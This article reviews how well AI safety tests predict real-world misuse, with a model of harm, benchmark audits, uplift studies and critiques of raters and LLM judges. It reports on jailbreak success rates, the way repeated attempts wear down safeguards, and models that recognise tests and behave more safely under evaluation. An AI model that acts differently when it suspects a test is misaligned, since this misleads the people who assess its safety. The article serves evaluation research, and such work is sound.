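# How well AI safety tests predict real-world misuse

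## From a model's answer to a harmful act

Some people want help from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with harmful acts such as writing a scam, breaking into a network or making a poison. Developers test new models for this risk before release and publish the results in a document called a system card. Most of the tests examine the text that the model produces, but harm occurs only if a person then understands the answer, acts on it and succeeds.

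*Misuse* means a person deliberately using a model to do harm. It does not include harm that a model does unprompted, though developers often report on both in the same document.

A harmless example shows how the usual tests differ. Suppose a newspaper's crossword competition forbids outside help, and a developer wants its chatbot to refuse contestants who ask for solutions. A contestant who asks anyway is misusing the chatbot. The developer could write 300 requests for help with clues, run the same 300 through every new version, and measure the share that the chatbot declines (its *refusal rate*). This is a *static benchmark*, a fixed set of prompts scored the same way each time, with no human user. Or the developer could pay people outside the competition to read the answers and label each one as useful or useless for cheating. This is *third-party annotation*, and sometimes another model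 does the labelling. In *red-teaming*, testers deliberately try to get the forbidden output, for example by presenting a clue as vocabulary homework.

*Uplift* is how much better people do a task with the model than with the other tools they already have. In the crossword example, this is the only test in which people try to solve the puzzle. The developer would let all the contestants use a dictionary and a search engine, give a random half of them the chatbot too, and compare the finished grids.

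### How developers and trackers report the tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and treats capabilities and safeguards separately. OpenAI tests the models' capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI systems, and compares the results with thresholds it calls High and Critical. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry. OpenAI also disclosed that the models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and that it had adjusted what they refuse as a result.

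*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes several of OpenAI's descriptions of biology tests. For one test, Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and had the model estimate the probability that the experiment supported each hypothesis. In another, the firm Sequitur Research asked Astra to modify the DNA of three benign organisms in a simulated laboratory and to design a way of checking its first findings. The model works alone in both tests, so a high capability score is evidence that it knows a good deal of biology but doesn't show what an untrained person could do with that knowledge in a real laboratory.

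A model's safety and capability scores may come from different settings. In an August 2026 update on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI explained that it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting (the least computation before an answer), because most usage looks like that, and capability tests at maximum effort, to get an upper bound. Each choice makes sense by itself, but the two scores together don't describe the model at any one setting. Safety test prompts can also be harder than typical requests. In its GPT-5.2 system card of December 2025, OpenAI noted that it had built one set of safety benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

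Refusal rates also depend on a product's safeguards as well as its underlying model. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested variants that shared one underlying model but had different safeguards. An early variant, with OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

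SecureBio also maintains BioTIER, a static benchmark of 542 prompts written by PhD-level experts. Its three tiers range from ordinary biology that SecureBio thinks everyone should be able to ask about to topics it would restrict. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) explains that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, so the organisation now repeats the test after release. Most models held steady between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign prompts to 57%.

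The broadest independent record is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which in early December 2026 held 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and it gathers attacks from public red-teaming competitions, 19 of them since September 2024. Two of the benchmarks put jailbreak attacks to 54 models in search of help with chemical or biological weapons. The score is the chance that a safeguard breaks within one attempt. For GPT-6.2 Astra that chance is 1.4% in chemistry and 2.9% in biology; for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon it is 5.7% and 6.2%. (The tracker's best-known neighbour to these, a benchmark of how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks, concerns unprompted behaviour and so has no bearing on misuse.)

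A determined person will try again after a refusal, so the success rate for one attempt understates their chance of eventually succeeding. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 50 attempts at 1.4% would succeed at least once about half the time, and 50 at 5.7% about 95% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a person who learns from each refusal gains more than one who repeats a failed trick, which helps little. The news site iAfrica, summarising a TechCrunch report on the tracker, notes that the chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

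GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* describes a field with no agreed way to judge whether a developer's safeguards work or to compare safeguards across models.

### The chain from answer to harm

None of the figures above is an amount of harm. The steps in between are easier to see as a product:

extra harm = N × c × (p1 − p0) × s

N is the number of attempts at a harmful act, and c is the share of those attempts that the model assists. p1 is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model's help, p0 is the chance that it succeeds without that help, and s is the severity of one success. This expression is meant for explanation and is not a working risk model.

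Refusal tests and red-teaming give evidence about c, and capability tests give indirect evidence about p1. The remaining terms depend on the world outside the model: how many people try to cause harm, what they can already do with a search engine and a textbook, and how bad the result is.

In an example with invented numbers, people make 10,000 attempts at some harmful act, and each success counts as one unit of harm. Without a model, 1% of attempts, or 100, succeed. Model A assists 5% of the attempts and raises their chance of success from 1% to 4%. Model B assists only 2% but is more capable, and raises their chance of success to 16%.

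Model A: 10,000 × 0.05 × (0.04 − 0.01) = 15 extra successes

Model B: 10,000 × 0.02 × (0.16 − 0.01) = 30 extra successes

Model B refuses more often than Model A, 98% of the time against 95%, but does twice as much harm. To match A's harm, B would have to assist only 1% of attempts, a fifth of A's share. A model that assisted everyone but taught them nothing useful (p1 equal to p0) would add no harm, yet it would score very poorly on a refusal benchmark.

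The formula simplifies by assuming that a refused user falls back to p0, as if they had never opened the chatbot. A real person may learn something useful from a partial answer, or may give up, in which case the refusal does more good than the formula implies. They may also turn to another model with weaker safeguards. If such models are freely available, p0 should already account for them, and it rises every time someone releases a better one.

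The example holds N and s fixed, but a more capable model might well attract more attempts, and its help could make a successful attack worse rather than more likely. People who know how to talk a model past its safeguards may also know the field and need the help least. Multiplying an average c by an average gain would then overstate the harm. It would understate the harm if the model instead helps experts more than novices.

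### What "predict" can mean

The claim that a safety test predicts misuse could mean that the test ranks models correctly, forecasts how much harm will follow, or can rule harm out. A test might do one of these well and fail at the others.

Ranking models needs the least data, because N and s cancel out when they are the same for every model compared. Even so, the refusal rate ranked A and B in the wrong order. It would have ranked them correctly if both models had raised the chance of success by the same amount. A refusal benchmark is therefore most trustworthy for comparing models of similar capability, and least trustworthy for comparing a new flagship with its weaker predecessor.

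Forecasting the amount of harm requires every term, and a modest error in one term can change some forecasts much more than others. If the true p0 in the example were 3% instead of 1%, because people could already find more online than the tester thought, model A's extra successes would fall by two thirds, from 15 to 5, while model B's would fall by about 13%, from 30 to 26.

Ruling harm out takes less evidence, because a product is close to zero if any one of its factors is. If the model can't help with the task even at full effort, it hardly matters how often it refuses. Capability tests at maximum effort rely on this reasoning, which holds only if the test finds the model's upper limit. If a model recognised the test and held back, the test would underestimate what it can do. In passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness (recognising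 that it is being tested) than GPT-6 Astra did.

Ruling out harm through refusals is harder. If a model refuses all 300 prompts in a benchmark, its true failure rate could still be about 1% (the upper end of a 95% interval), even assuming the prompts are a random sample of what malicious users ask. With model B's capability, a 1% failure rate over 10,000 attempts is enough for 15 extra successes. A test that fails to rule out harm removes one reason to think harm won't occur, but it doesn't show that harm will occur.

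### The argument that uplift goes unmeasured

The usual tests don't measure uplift, p1 − p0. This is the central criticism in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The paper argues that static benchmarks, outside raters and red-teaming all have this gap.

They argue that benchmarks test the model in isolation and can't capture harm that builds up over a long exchange with a user. They also point to evidence that scores on safety benchmarks often correlate with general capability, so a developer can present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. Tests with outside raters do involve people, but as judges of the model's answers rather than as its users. In their example, Google asked domain experts to judge whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical,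 biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Nobody observed what a person who wanted those answers would have done with them.

Red-teaming comes closer to imitating a real attacker, and Vaccaro and colleagues regard it as essential. They object that the exercise ends as soon as the model produces harmful text, and that reports rarely include a baseline showing what the same motivated person could have done with a web search.

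The proposed experiment has three conditions: people do the task with ordinary tools, the model does it alone, and people do it with the model. Uplift is measured by comparing the first condition with the third, and is expressed as a ratio. The model-alone condition would catch cases where the person merely passes on what the model wrote.

This seems right as a description of what the three methods measure, and the late-2026 reports support it, since neither a break rate per attempt nor a score in a simulated laboratory includes p0. Its implications are less clear. Developers do run some uplift studies alongside the usual tests, and Vaccaro and colleagues themselves list nine public evaluations, four of which give no sample size. An uplift trial also has gaps. It doesn't measure how many people will try, and for ethical reasons the participants usually have to do a harmless substitute task,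 which may not resemble the dangerous one.

The larger gap in the argument is that a benchmark could predict uplift without measuring it. A benchmark with no human user could still track uplift closely if the models that score high on it are also the ones that help people most. Vaccaro and colleagues don't deny this, and even propose forecasting uplift from benchmark scores. Only data can show whether that would work, and their position paper reports no new experiments.

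## Audits of static safety benchmarks

Researchers have begun to audit static safety benchmarks with methods from psychometrics, the field that designs and checks psychological and educational tests. They mainly examine *construct validity*, the degree to which a score measures what the benchmark's makers claim. These audits compare benchmark scores with one another or with a benchmark's stated aims, but not with actual harm, so a benchmark could pass every audit and still predict misuse badly.

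### Refusal tests and knowledge tests

Most misuse benchmarks are either refusal tests or knowledge tests. A refusal test measures how often a model refuses a list of harmful requests, such as the 400 in the widely used HarmBench. A knowledge test measures how well a model answers questions on subjects that could help someone do harm. One of the best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test whose subjects include biology and cybersecurity.

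A refusal count is relevant to c (the share of attempts assisted) in the formula for extra harm, but it doesn't measure whether the help was useful. A model that agrees and then writes nonsense scores as badly as one that supplies working instructions.

Knowledge tests help estimate p1 (the chance of success with help), but they don't measure whether the model would help a malicious user at all. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused fewer than 0.1% of the questions in WMDP, despite their strong safety training. Both models are old now, but the result is explained by the questions, most of which are only adjacent to misuse. A student revising for a virology exam might ask the same things. Answering them doesn't break a developer's rules, so the score is almost no evidence of how well a model's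 safeguards work.

Brown and colleagues also argue that most existing safety tasks are too easy to reveal uplift, because people can solve them with a web search or a freely downloadable model without safety training. If they are right, whether a model complies with or refuses such a request makes little difference to the harm done.

A refusal test and a knowledge test use different questions, so multiplying c from the first by p1 from the second can be misleading. The requests that a model answers may be the mild ones, where its expert knowledge makes no difference.

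AgentHarm, a test of *agents* (models that use software tools to carry out tasks), avoids this problem by scoring how much of a harmful job the agent completes. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that this score doesn't separately count whether the agent refused. An agent that refuses and one that tries but fails can both look safe. That may be fair at the time of the test, since neither has helped anyone much, but a more capable successor to the agent that failed will probably finish the job.

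### What the benchmarks cover

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. The team searched preprints and papers from the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI fairness for "benchmark" alongside terms such as "safety", "privacy" and "red teaming". Two authors coded a trial batch of ten and compared their labels. The team then revised its rules and divided up the benchmarks, and a second author checked each assignment. After 160 benchmarks, the team had stopped finding new patterns, but it continued to 210 to make sure.

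In an audit of 210 safety benchmarks, 170 (81%) cover only known, predefined risks, typically with fixed prompts. Another 33 search for new forms of risks that researchers already anticipate. Five test for problems that other fields have documented but safety testers tend to overlook, and only two look for risks that nobody has foreseen. The format is also narrow, as 143 benchmarks (68%) use isolated, single-turn exchanges and 186 (89%) use fixed data.

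For misuse, I would expect the single-turn format to matter more than the focus on known risks.

Most fraud and hacking probably follows familiar patterns that a list of known risks can capture. But a person working on a harmful project will usually ask more than one question.

The review also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) use pass or fail rates as their main or only measure. In these averages, a request for an insulting message can count as much as a request for a nerve agent. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels, for example with earlier research or industry standards. The other 22 rely on the authors' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason. Most safety benchmarks therefore contain no usable information about s, the severity of a success. They also don't show how often people make each kind of request,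 so Yu and colleagues propose weighting failure rates by prevalence.

These percentages cover all kinds of safety benchmarks, including tests of bias, fairness and privacy, so the figures for misuse benchmarks alone could differ. The 210 benchmarks are not a random sample, and Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative.

### Whether HarmBench measures one thing

Averaging many items into one score makes most sense if the items measure the same attribute. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether this condition holds for refusal, using data from HELM Safety, Stanford University's public leaderboard, which tests many models on the same five datasets. Four of the five plausibly measure a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

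Three of those four were *saturated*, meaning that almost every model passes almost every item. Mean pass rates on SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest lie between 0.92 and 0.94. A saturated test can still reveal an unusually bad model, but it is little use for ranking the others. HarmBench, with a pass rate of 0.67, was the only one with enough variation to analyse. The audit covers 81 models and 398 of HarmBench's 400 items. Two language models had graded every answer, and Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only if both gave full marks, so any grading errors carry over into the results.

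Their main tool was *item response theory*, which psychometricians use to separate the ability of the person taking a test from the properties of its questions. In a common version, each test-taker (here, a language model) has an ability θ, and each item has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones:

chance of a pass = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

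A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing it. If a is 1, a model one unit above the item's difficulty passes 73% of the time, and a model one unit below passes 27% of the time. If a is 3, those chances become 95% and 5%.

This version assumes that one ability is enough to explain the results on every item. Suppose an exam mixes French and arithmetic, and some pupils pass the French but fail the arithmetic while others do the reverse. A single number for each pupil would predict their answers poorly, and two numbers, one for each subject, would predict them better.

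Stewart and colleagues looked for the same pattern in HarmBench. They hid 20% of the passes and failures, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and predicted the hidden results. They did this five times with different splits. Their measure of error, *log-loss*, is higher when a prediction gives a lower probability to the actual result. Guessing 50% every time gives a log-loss of 0.693. The last column below converts each log-loss into the average probability (the geometric mean) that the predictions gave to the actual result.

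| Statistical model | Log-loss on hidden results | Average probability given to the true result |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, as in the formula | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, best version | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three dimensions, by type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven dimensions, by topic of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

The drop from 0.470 to 0.258 overstates the case against a single dimension. A simpler one-dimensional model, which assumes that all items discriminate equally well, reached 0.330, so the 0.470 probably reflects a poor fit as well as a missing dimension. It is fairer to compare 0.258 with 0.322, the result from a one-dimensional version that also gives each item a minimum chance of a pass. The three-dimensional model still performed better in all five splits.

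The three dimensions are direct harmful requests (199 items), requests embedded in a longer scenario (99), and requests to reproduce copyrighted text (100). A model with seven dimensions predicted about equally well but needed more parameters. The data therefore rule out a single dimension but don't establish how many there are.

Copyright items differ most from the others. Ability on direct requests correlates at 0.785 with ability on scenarios, but ability on copyright items correlates with these two at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with judging a request harmful. When they removed the copyright items, two dimensions still did better than one in every split, but only by 0.278 to 0.293. The audit is therefore strong evidence against using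 HarmBench's overall score to measure refusal, but much weaker evidence against using a score that excludes copyright.

The mix of items in a benchmark could matter a lot. Suppose a quarter of the items concern copyright. One model passes all of these and 60% of the rest, while another passes 40% of the copyright items and 80% of the rest. Both score 70% overall, but the first fails on twice as many of the requests that someone planning a crime might make.

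Stewart and colleagues also checked whether a model's developer affects its results on individual items, apart from its refusal ability. If two groups of pupils have the same ability but one does much worse on a particular question, that question probably depends on something else as well. Psychometricians call this kind of gap *differential item functioning*. Stewart and colleagues sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands by estimated refusal ability, then compared the two developers' pass rates on each item within each band. To set a threshold for a real difference, they simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer had no effect.

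When models were matched on a single overall score, 13 items crossed the threshold and a second statistical method flagged 17. When direct requests, scenarios and copyright were treated as separate abilities, the numbers fell to 1 and 2. Combining different behaviours into one score could produce this pattern. If one developer's models were especially good at withholding copyrighted text, their overall scores would rise, and they would be matched with models that handle other requests better.

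But the drop doesn't prove that the developers' models behave alike. The separate ability estimates come from the same items that the test examines, so they can hide a real difference between developers. The groups are also small, and models from one developer aren't independent because they share training methods. The test also doesn't show which models are safer overall. It flagged no items when Stewart and colleagues compared closed models with open ones, although the closed models had a much higher average score (0.776 against 0.507).

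### Whether similar tests agree

*Convergent validity* means that tests of the same attribute give similar results. For example, two thermometers used in the same set of rooms should both give their highest reading in the warmest room. *Discriminant validity* means that the results of tests of different attributes are less closely related, as the readings of a thermometer and a barometer should be.

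In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks (39 safety and 17 capability), using 53 models. They labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as refusal or reasoning, and excluded four saturated benchmarks and four whose scores depended too much on the format of the answers. They then compared how each pair of the remaining 48 ranked the models.

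Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked the models in similar orders, but safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. Many correlations were close to zero or negative among tests of refusal, among tests of bias, and among tests of the ability to detect unsafe content. A model's refusal ranking can therefore depend heavily on which refusal benchmark the developer chose.

In a regression, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). One multiple-choice refusal test produced model rankings closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of refusal tests with written answers. When Desai and colleagues classified formats only by whether a benchmark used an LLM judge (a language model that scores another's answers), a shared concept no longer predicted greater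 agreement.

Benchmarks for refusal and over-refusal (declining harmless requests) behaved as their designers intended. Models that scored well on one tended to score badly on the other, so a high refusal score partly reflects general caution. This isn't necessarily a flaw when forecasting misuse, because a model that refuses too much also helps fewer malicious users.

Desai and colleagues stress that weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove they are badly made. A test about weapons and a test about insults could both measure refusal well and still rank models differently. The problem arises when a developer reports one of them as evidence about refusal in general.

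Wang and colleagues found similar disagreement among three agent benchmarks, which ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, had the safest score on AgentHarm but the worst score for recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge, which asks models to judge records of what agents did. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on R-Judge's headline metric, beating five of the 21 models tested. Wang and colleagues also saw an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge in a small sample of seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models (+0.02).

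### Scores that rise with capability

The suspicion that safety scores partly measure general ability goes back to *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues. According to Desai and colleagues, it found that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a general capability score. A safety score that rises with capability could improve even as each misuse attempt assisted by the model became more dangerous.

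Later work supports a narrower version of the claim. In the data from Desai and colleagues, tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlate more strongly with capability tests than with one another. Refusal and over-refusal tests are exceptions. The "unsafe behaviour" group includes WMDP, a knowledge test whose scores would be expected to correlate with capability.

The correlation between safety scores and capability also depends on the metric. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records. For the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised, the correlation with MMLU was only 0.16, though it had been 0.85 among the first nine models they tested. Capability is therefore a serious confounder for some safety scores, but these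 results give little reason to dismiss refusal tests as merely measuring capability.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a benchmark prompt as a test may behave better than it would with a real user. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family did best.

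Models can tell tests from real use more easily when asked than they can notice a test unprompted. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) examined the written reasoning of open models on benchmarks of harmful requests. The reasoning mentioned a test in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark.

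Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises the conflicting results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness had only a limited effect on the behaviour of open reasoning models. Aranguri and Bloom found that it was associated with safer behaviour across models and that it inflated Kimi K2.5's refusal rate on one benchmark. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. This difference doesn't establish that suspicion made the model act more safely, because the episodes that aroused suspicion may have differed in other ways.

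When a model recognizes that it is being tested, a benchmark could also make it look more dangerous than it is. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a prompt as a test of ability than when it treated the prompt as a test of safety.

Suppose a model recognises half the prompts in a benchmark as tests and refuses all of those. If it complies with 2% of all the prompts, it complies with 4% of the prompts it takes for real, so real users asking similar questions would get help twice as often as the score implies. At the highest rate of test recognition that Feng and colleagues observed, the factor would be about 2.1. It could be larger if models also recognise tests without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues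 suggesting that knowledge of evaluations from training can make models act more safely even when their reasoning never mentions a test.

Refusals can also depend more on alarming words than on likely consequences. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) observed this pattern in many models in tests of the choices agents make on their own.

### What benchmarks are still good for

Defenders of static benchmarks usually argue that they are cheap, repeatable and useful for comparing versions of a model. They are certainly cheaper than a trial with human users, which needs new participants and a control group each time. Desai and colleagues' whole study of 53 models and 56 benchmarks took about 1,050 hours of computing on a data-centre chip.

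Repeating the same prompts also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose an old version of a model fails 15 of 300 prompts and a new version fails 9. If the two versions fail on entirely different prompts, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 31% of the time. If the 9 failures are all among the original 15, the new version passes six prompts that the old one failed and has no new failures, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. SecureBio relied on repeated prompts when it noticed that one Anthropic model had begun to answer many more benign biology prompts.

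*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues, which found that only 16% of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Comparing versions of the same model answers some of the criticisms. A saturated benchmark can still show that an update has damaged a safeguard, even though it can't identify the best of several good models. The mixture of behaviours in HarmBench matters less if the developer compares each type of request separately, and disagreement between refusal benchmarks matters less if the developer tracks one model over time with the same benchmark. Some evidence also suggests that tests of harmful compliance measure something in common. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models between safety on AgentHarm and on a separate jailbreak test,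 although the uncertainty interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97.

The defence works less well for a new generation of models. Results from EvalDetectBench suggest that newer models are better at recognising tests than older ones, so part of a new model's higher refusal rate may come from recognising the test.

Repeating a benchmark's prompts doesn't measure what they leave out, such as how severe a successful attack would be or what a person could have done without the model. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks in universities and industry and found a gap between what the benchmarks are supposed to do and how useful they are for evaluating deployed systems. Five interviews are too few to represent the field, but the evidence from the audits is consistent with their proposal to connect benchmarks directly to the settings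 in which people use the models and to improve communication between academic researchers and the companies that run the models.

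## Studies of outside raters and automated judges

A benchmark such as HarmBench tests a model with 400 harmful requests. Third-party annotators, either people or other models, usually judge which of the answers are harmful.

### How labelling works

The testers first write a *rubric*, which defines each score. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, the rubric runs from 1 for an outright refusal to 5 for full compliance, and an answer counts as harmful if it scores 3 or higher. A score of 3 covers partial help with heavy caveats or incomplete instructions, so a threshold of 4 would make the same models look safer.

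The testers then choose raters. Crowd workers are cheaper and easier to recruit, but an expert is more likely to notice that a chemical procedure would fail. The *Coin Flip* researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and used a commercial labelling service for another 4,272, with a ten-question quiz to screen the labellers. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of dangerous science questions, relied on three PhD candidates, who needed an average of 1.47 hours per sample. At that rate, labelling one model's answers to all 2,400 of its harmful questions would take about 3,500 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work for one person.

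Raters disagree, so testers have to combine their scores, usually by majority vote or averaging, and both methods lose information. Scores of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three scores of 3, and a two-to-one vote discards the outvoted rater's objection even if only that rater noticed that the model's instructions wouldn't work.

Testers use an LLM judge instead of human raters mainly because it costs less. They give the judge the rubric, the request and the answer, and record its score. They normally compare the judge with human raters on a small sample, then use it to grade the rest. Some projects combine the two. In SciHazard, three language models voted on each question's severity, and human experts settled the ties.

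### What a rater can't see

In the crossword example, a rater would see a request for help with a clue, followed by a nine-letter answer. The rater wouldn't know whether the person had entered the competition, had already found the word in a dictionary, or went on to write it in the grid. The rater would also have to solve the puzzle to know whether the word was correct.

These gaps correspond to terms in the formula for extra harm. Who is asking determines whether the request counts toward N, the number of harmful attempts. The asker's existing knowledge affects p0, their chance of success without the model. Their next steps, and whether the model's answer works, affect p1, their chance of success with it.

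A rater with enough expertise and time could check whether an answer works, but many rubrics don't require it. *Coin Flip* had its labellers judge whether the model was willing to comply, so they could label malicious code as harmful even if it would never run. This is a reasonable way to test a safeguard, but it gives evidence about c, the share of attempts that the model assists, and almost none about p1.

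*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu et al., IASEAI 2026) measured how safety ratings change when the rater knows more about the user. The researchers collected health and money advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Healthcare and finance professionals wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability who might ask for such advice. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, then scored the advice for safety from 1 to 7, with and without the profiles.

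Answers scored without a profile averaged about 5, or safe. For highly vulnerable people, the same answers averaged about 3, or somewhat unsafe. The drop appeared with all three models and both subjects. Scores for people with low vulnerability stayed about the same or rose. Real users might mention some of their circumstances, so the researchers also added up to five facts from a profile to each question. The models' new answers scored better for highly vulnerable users, but a gap of about one point remained.

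The study concerns user welfare, where the person asking is also the potential victim, so it bears on misuse only by analogy. For example, an explanation of a laboratory technique might be useless to someone without a laboratory, unnecessary for a trained biologist and valuable to someone in between. Even for welfare, the size of the drop is uncertain, because the judge had instructions to consider the profile, which made some change likely, and Kempermann and colleagues didn't compare its scores with human experts' scores.

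### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement, the share of answers to which two raters give the same label, can be misleading when harmful answers are rare. Suppose two raters label 100 answers as follows:

| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: harmful** | 5 | 5 |
| **Rater A: harmless** | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90% of the answers, but on only 5 of the 15 that at least one of them considered harmful. If each rater had given out ten "harmful" labels at random, they would still have agreed about 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). *Cohen's kappa*, written κ, corrects for this:

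κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both raters had called half the answers harmful and agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 50% and κ would be 0.80. A low κ can therefore result from a set of answers that are mostly harmful or mostly harmless, as well as from confused raters.

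*Krippendorff's alpha*, or α, uses a similar scale. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that it also works with more than two raters, missing labels and ordered scores, and that a negative value means raters disagree systematically. Both statistics measure consistency, so raters who share a mistaken idea of what is dangerous will score very well on either.

### How much raters disagree

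Recent studies of ordinary human raters are small but find fairly good agreement. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable chatbot behaviour, six annotators decided whether answers broke a given rule. They agreed with an LLM judge 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71) and with one another about as well. In *Coin Flip*, the researchers reviewed 90 of their hired labellers' decisions and agreed with 95% of them, though this figure is not corrected for chance agreement.

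*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared labels from several language models on BeaverTails, an older public dataset for safety training. Every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the samples. Earlier research found that people disagree more than models do on such tasks, so relabelling BeaverTails with different people might change at least 3,000 to 6,000 labels. This is an extrapolation, since nobody relabelled the dataset.

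Experts don't necessarily agree with each other more than other raters do. When SciHazard's three PhD candidates gave each answer a single harmfulness score, their agreement (α) was only 0.568. When they separately scored how executable the answer was and how much risk it added beyond public knowledge, α rose to 0.811 and 0.768. Li and colleagues think a single score forces raters to weigh unlike things against each other. One answer may give complete instructions for causing a fairly minor harm, while another describes a highly destructive weapon but omits details needed to build it, and each expert will compare the two differently.

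Combining the separate scores into one number gave an α of 0.832. Part of that agreement probably comes from the formula, which also multiplies by the question's severity, a number that didn't depend on the three raters. The improvement on the separate questions is better evidence that experts agree more when the rubric is specific.

LLM judges also disagree with one another. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a study of defences against jailbreaks, found only a moderate correlation between different judges' verdicts on the same answers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at recognising explicit harms such as violence. They may also struggle to spot help with fraud, because a persuasive message to a stranger can look harmless by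 itself.

### Errors by automated judges

The *Coin Flip* audit tested four LLM judges on answers that four open models gave to 100 HarmBench requests, mostly under jailbreak attacks. On average, the judges matched the human labels only slightly better than a coin flip would. The researchers attribute this to how judges are validated. Developers usually validate them on ordinary answers, but jailbreaks can produce strange and garbled text, and different models write in different styles.

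People labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so a judge that does badly on this set could still be right about most answers in a typical benchmark.

The finding is more damaging for reported attack success rates, because they count flagged answers as successes. Suppose a judge flags 40 of 100 answers and half of those flags are wrong. Removing the wrong flags lowers the attack success rate from 40% to 20%. *Coin Flip* recommends this kind of adjustment, although the correction doesn't add back harmful answers the judge missed.

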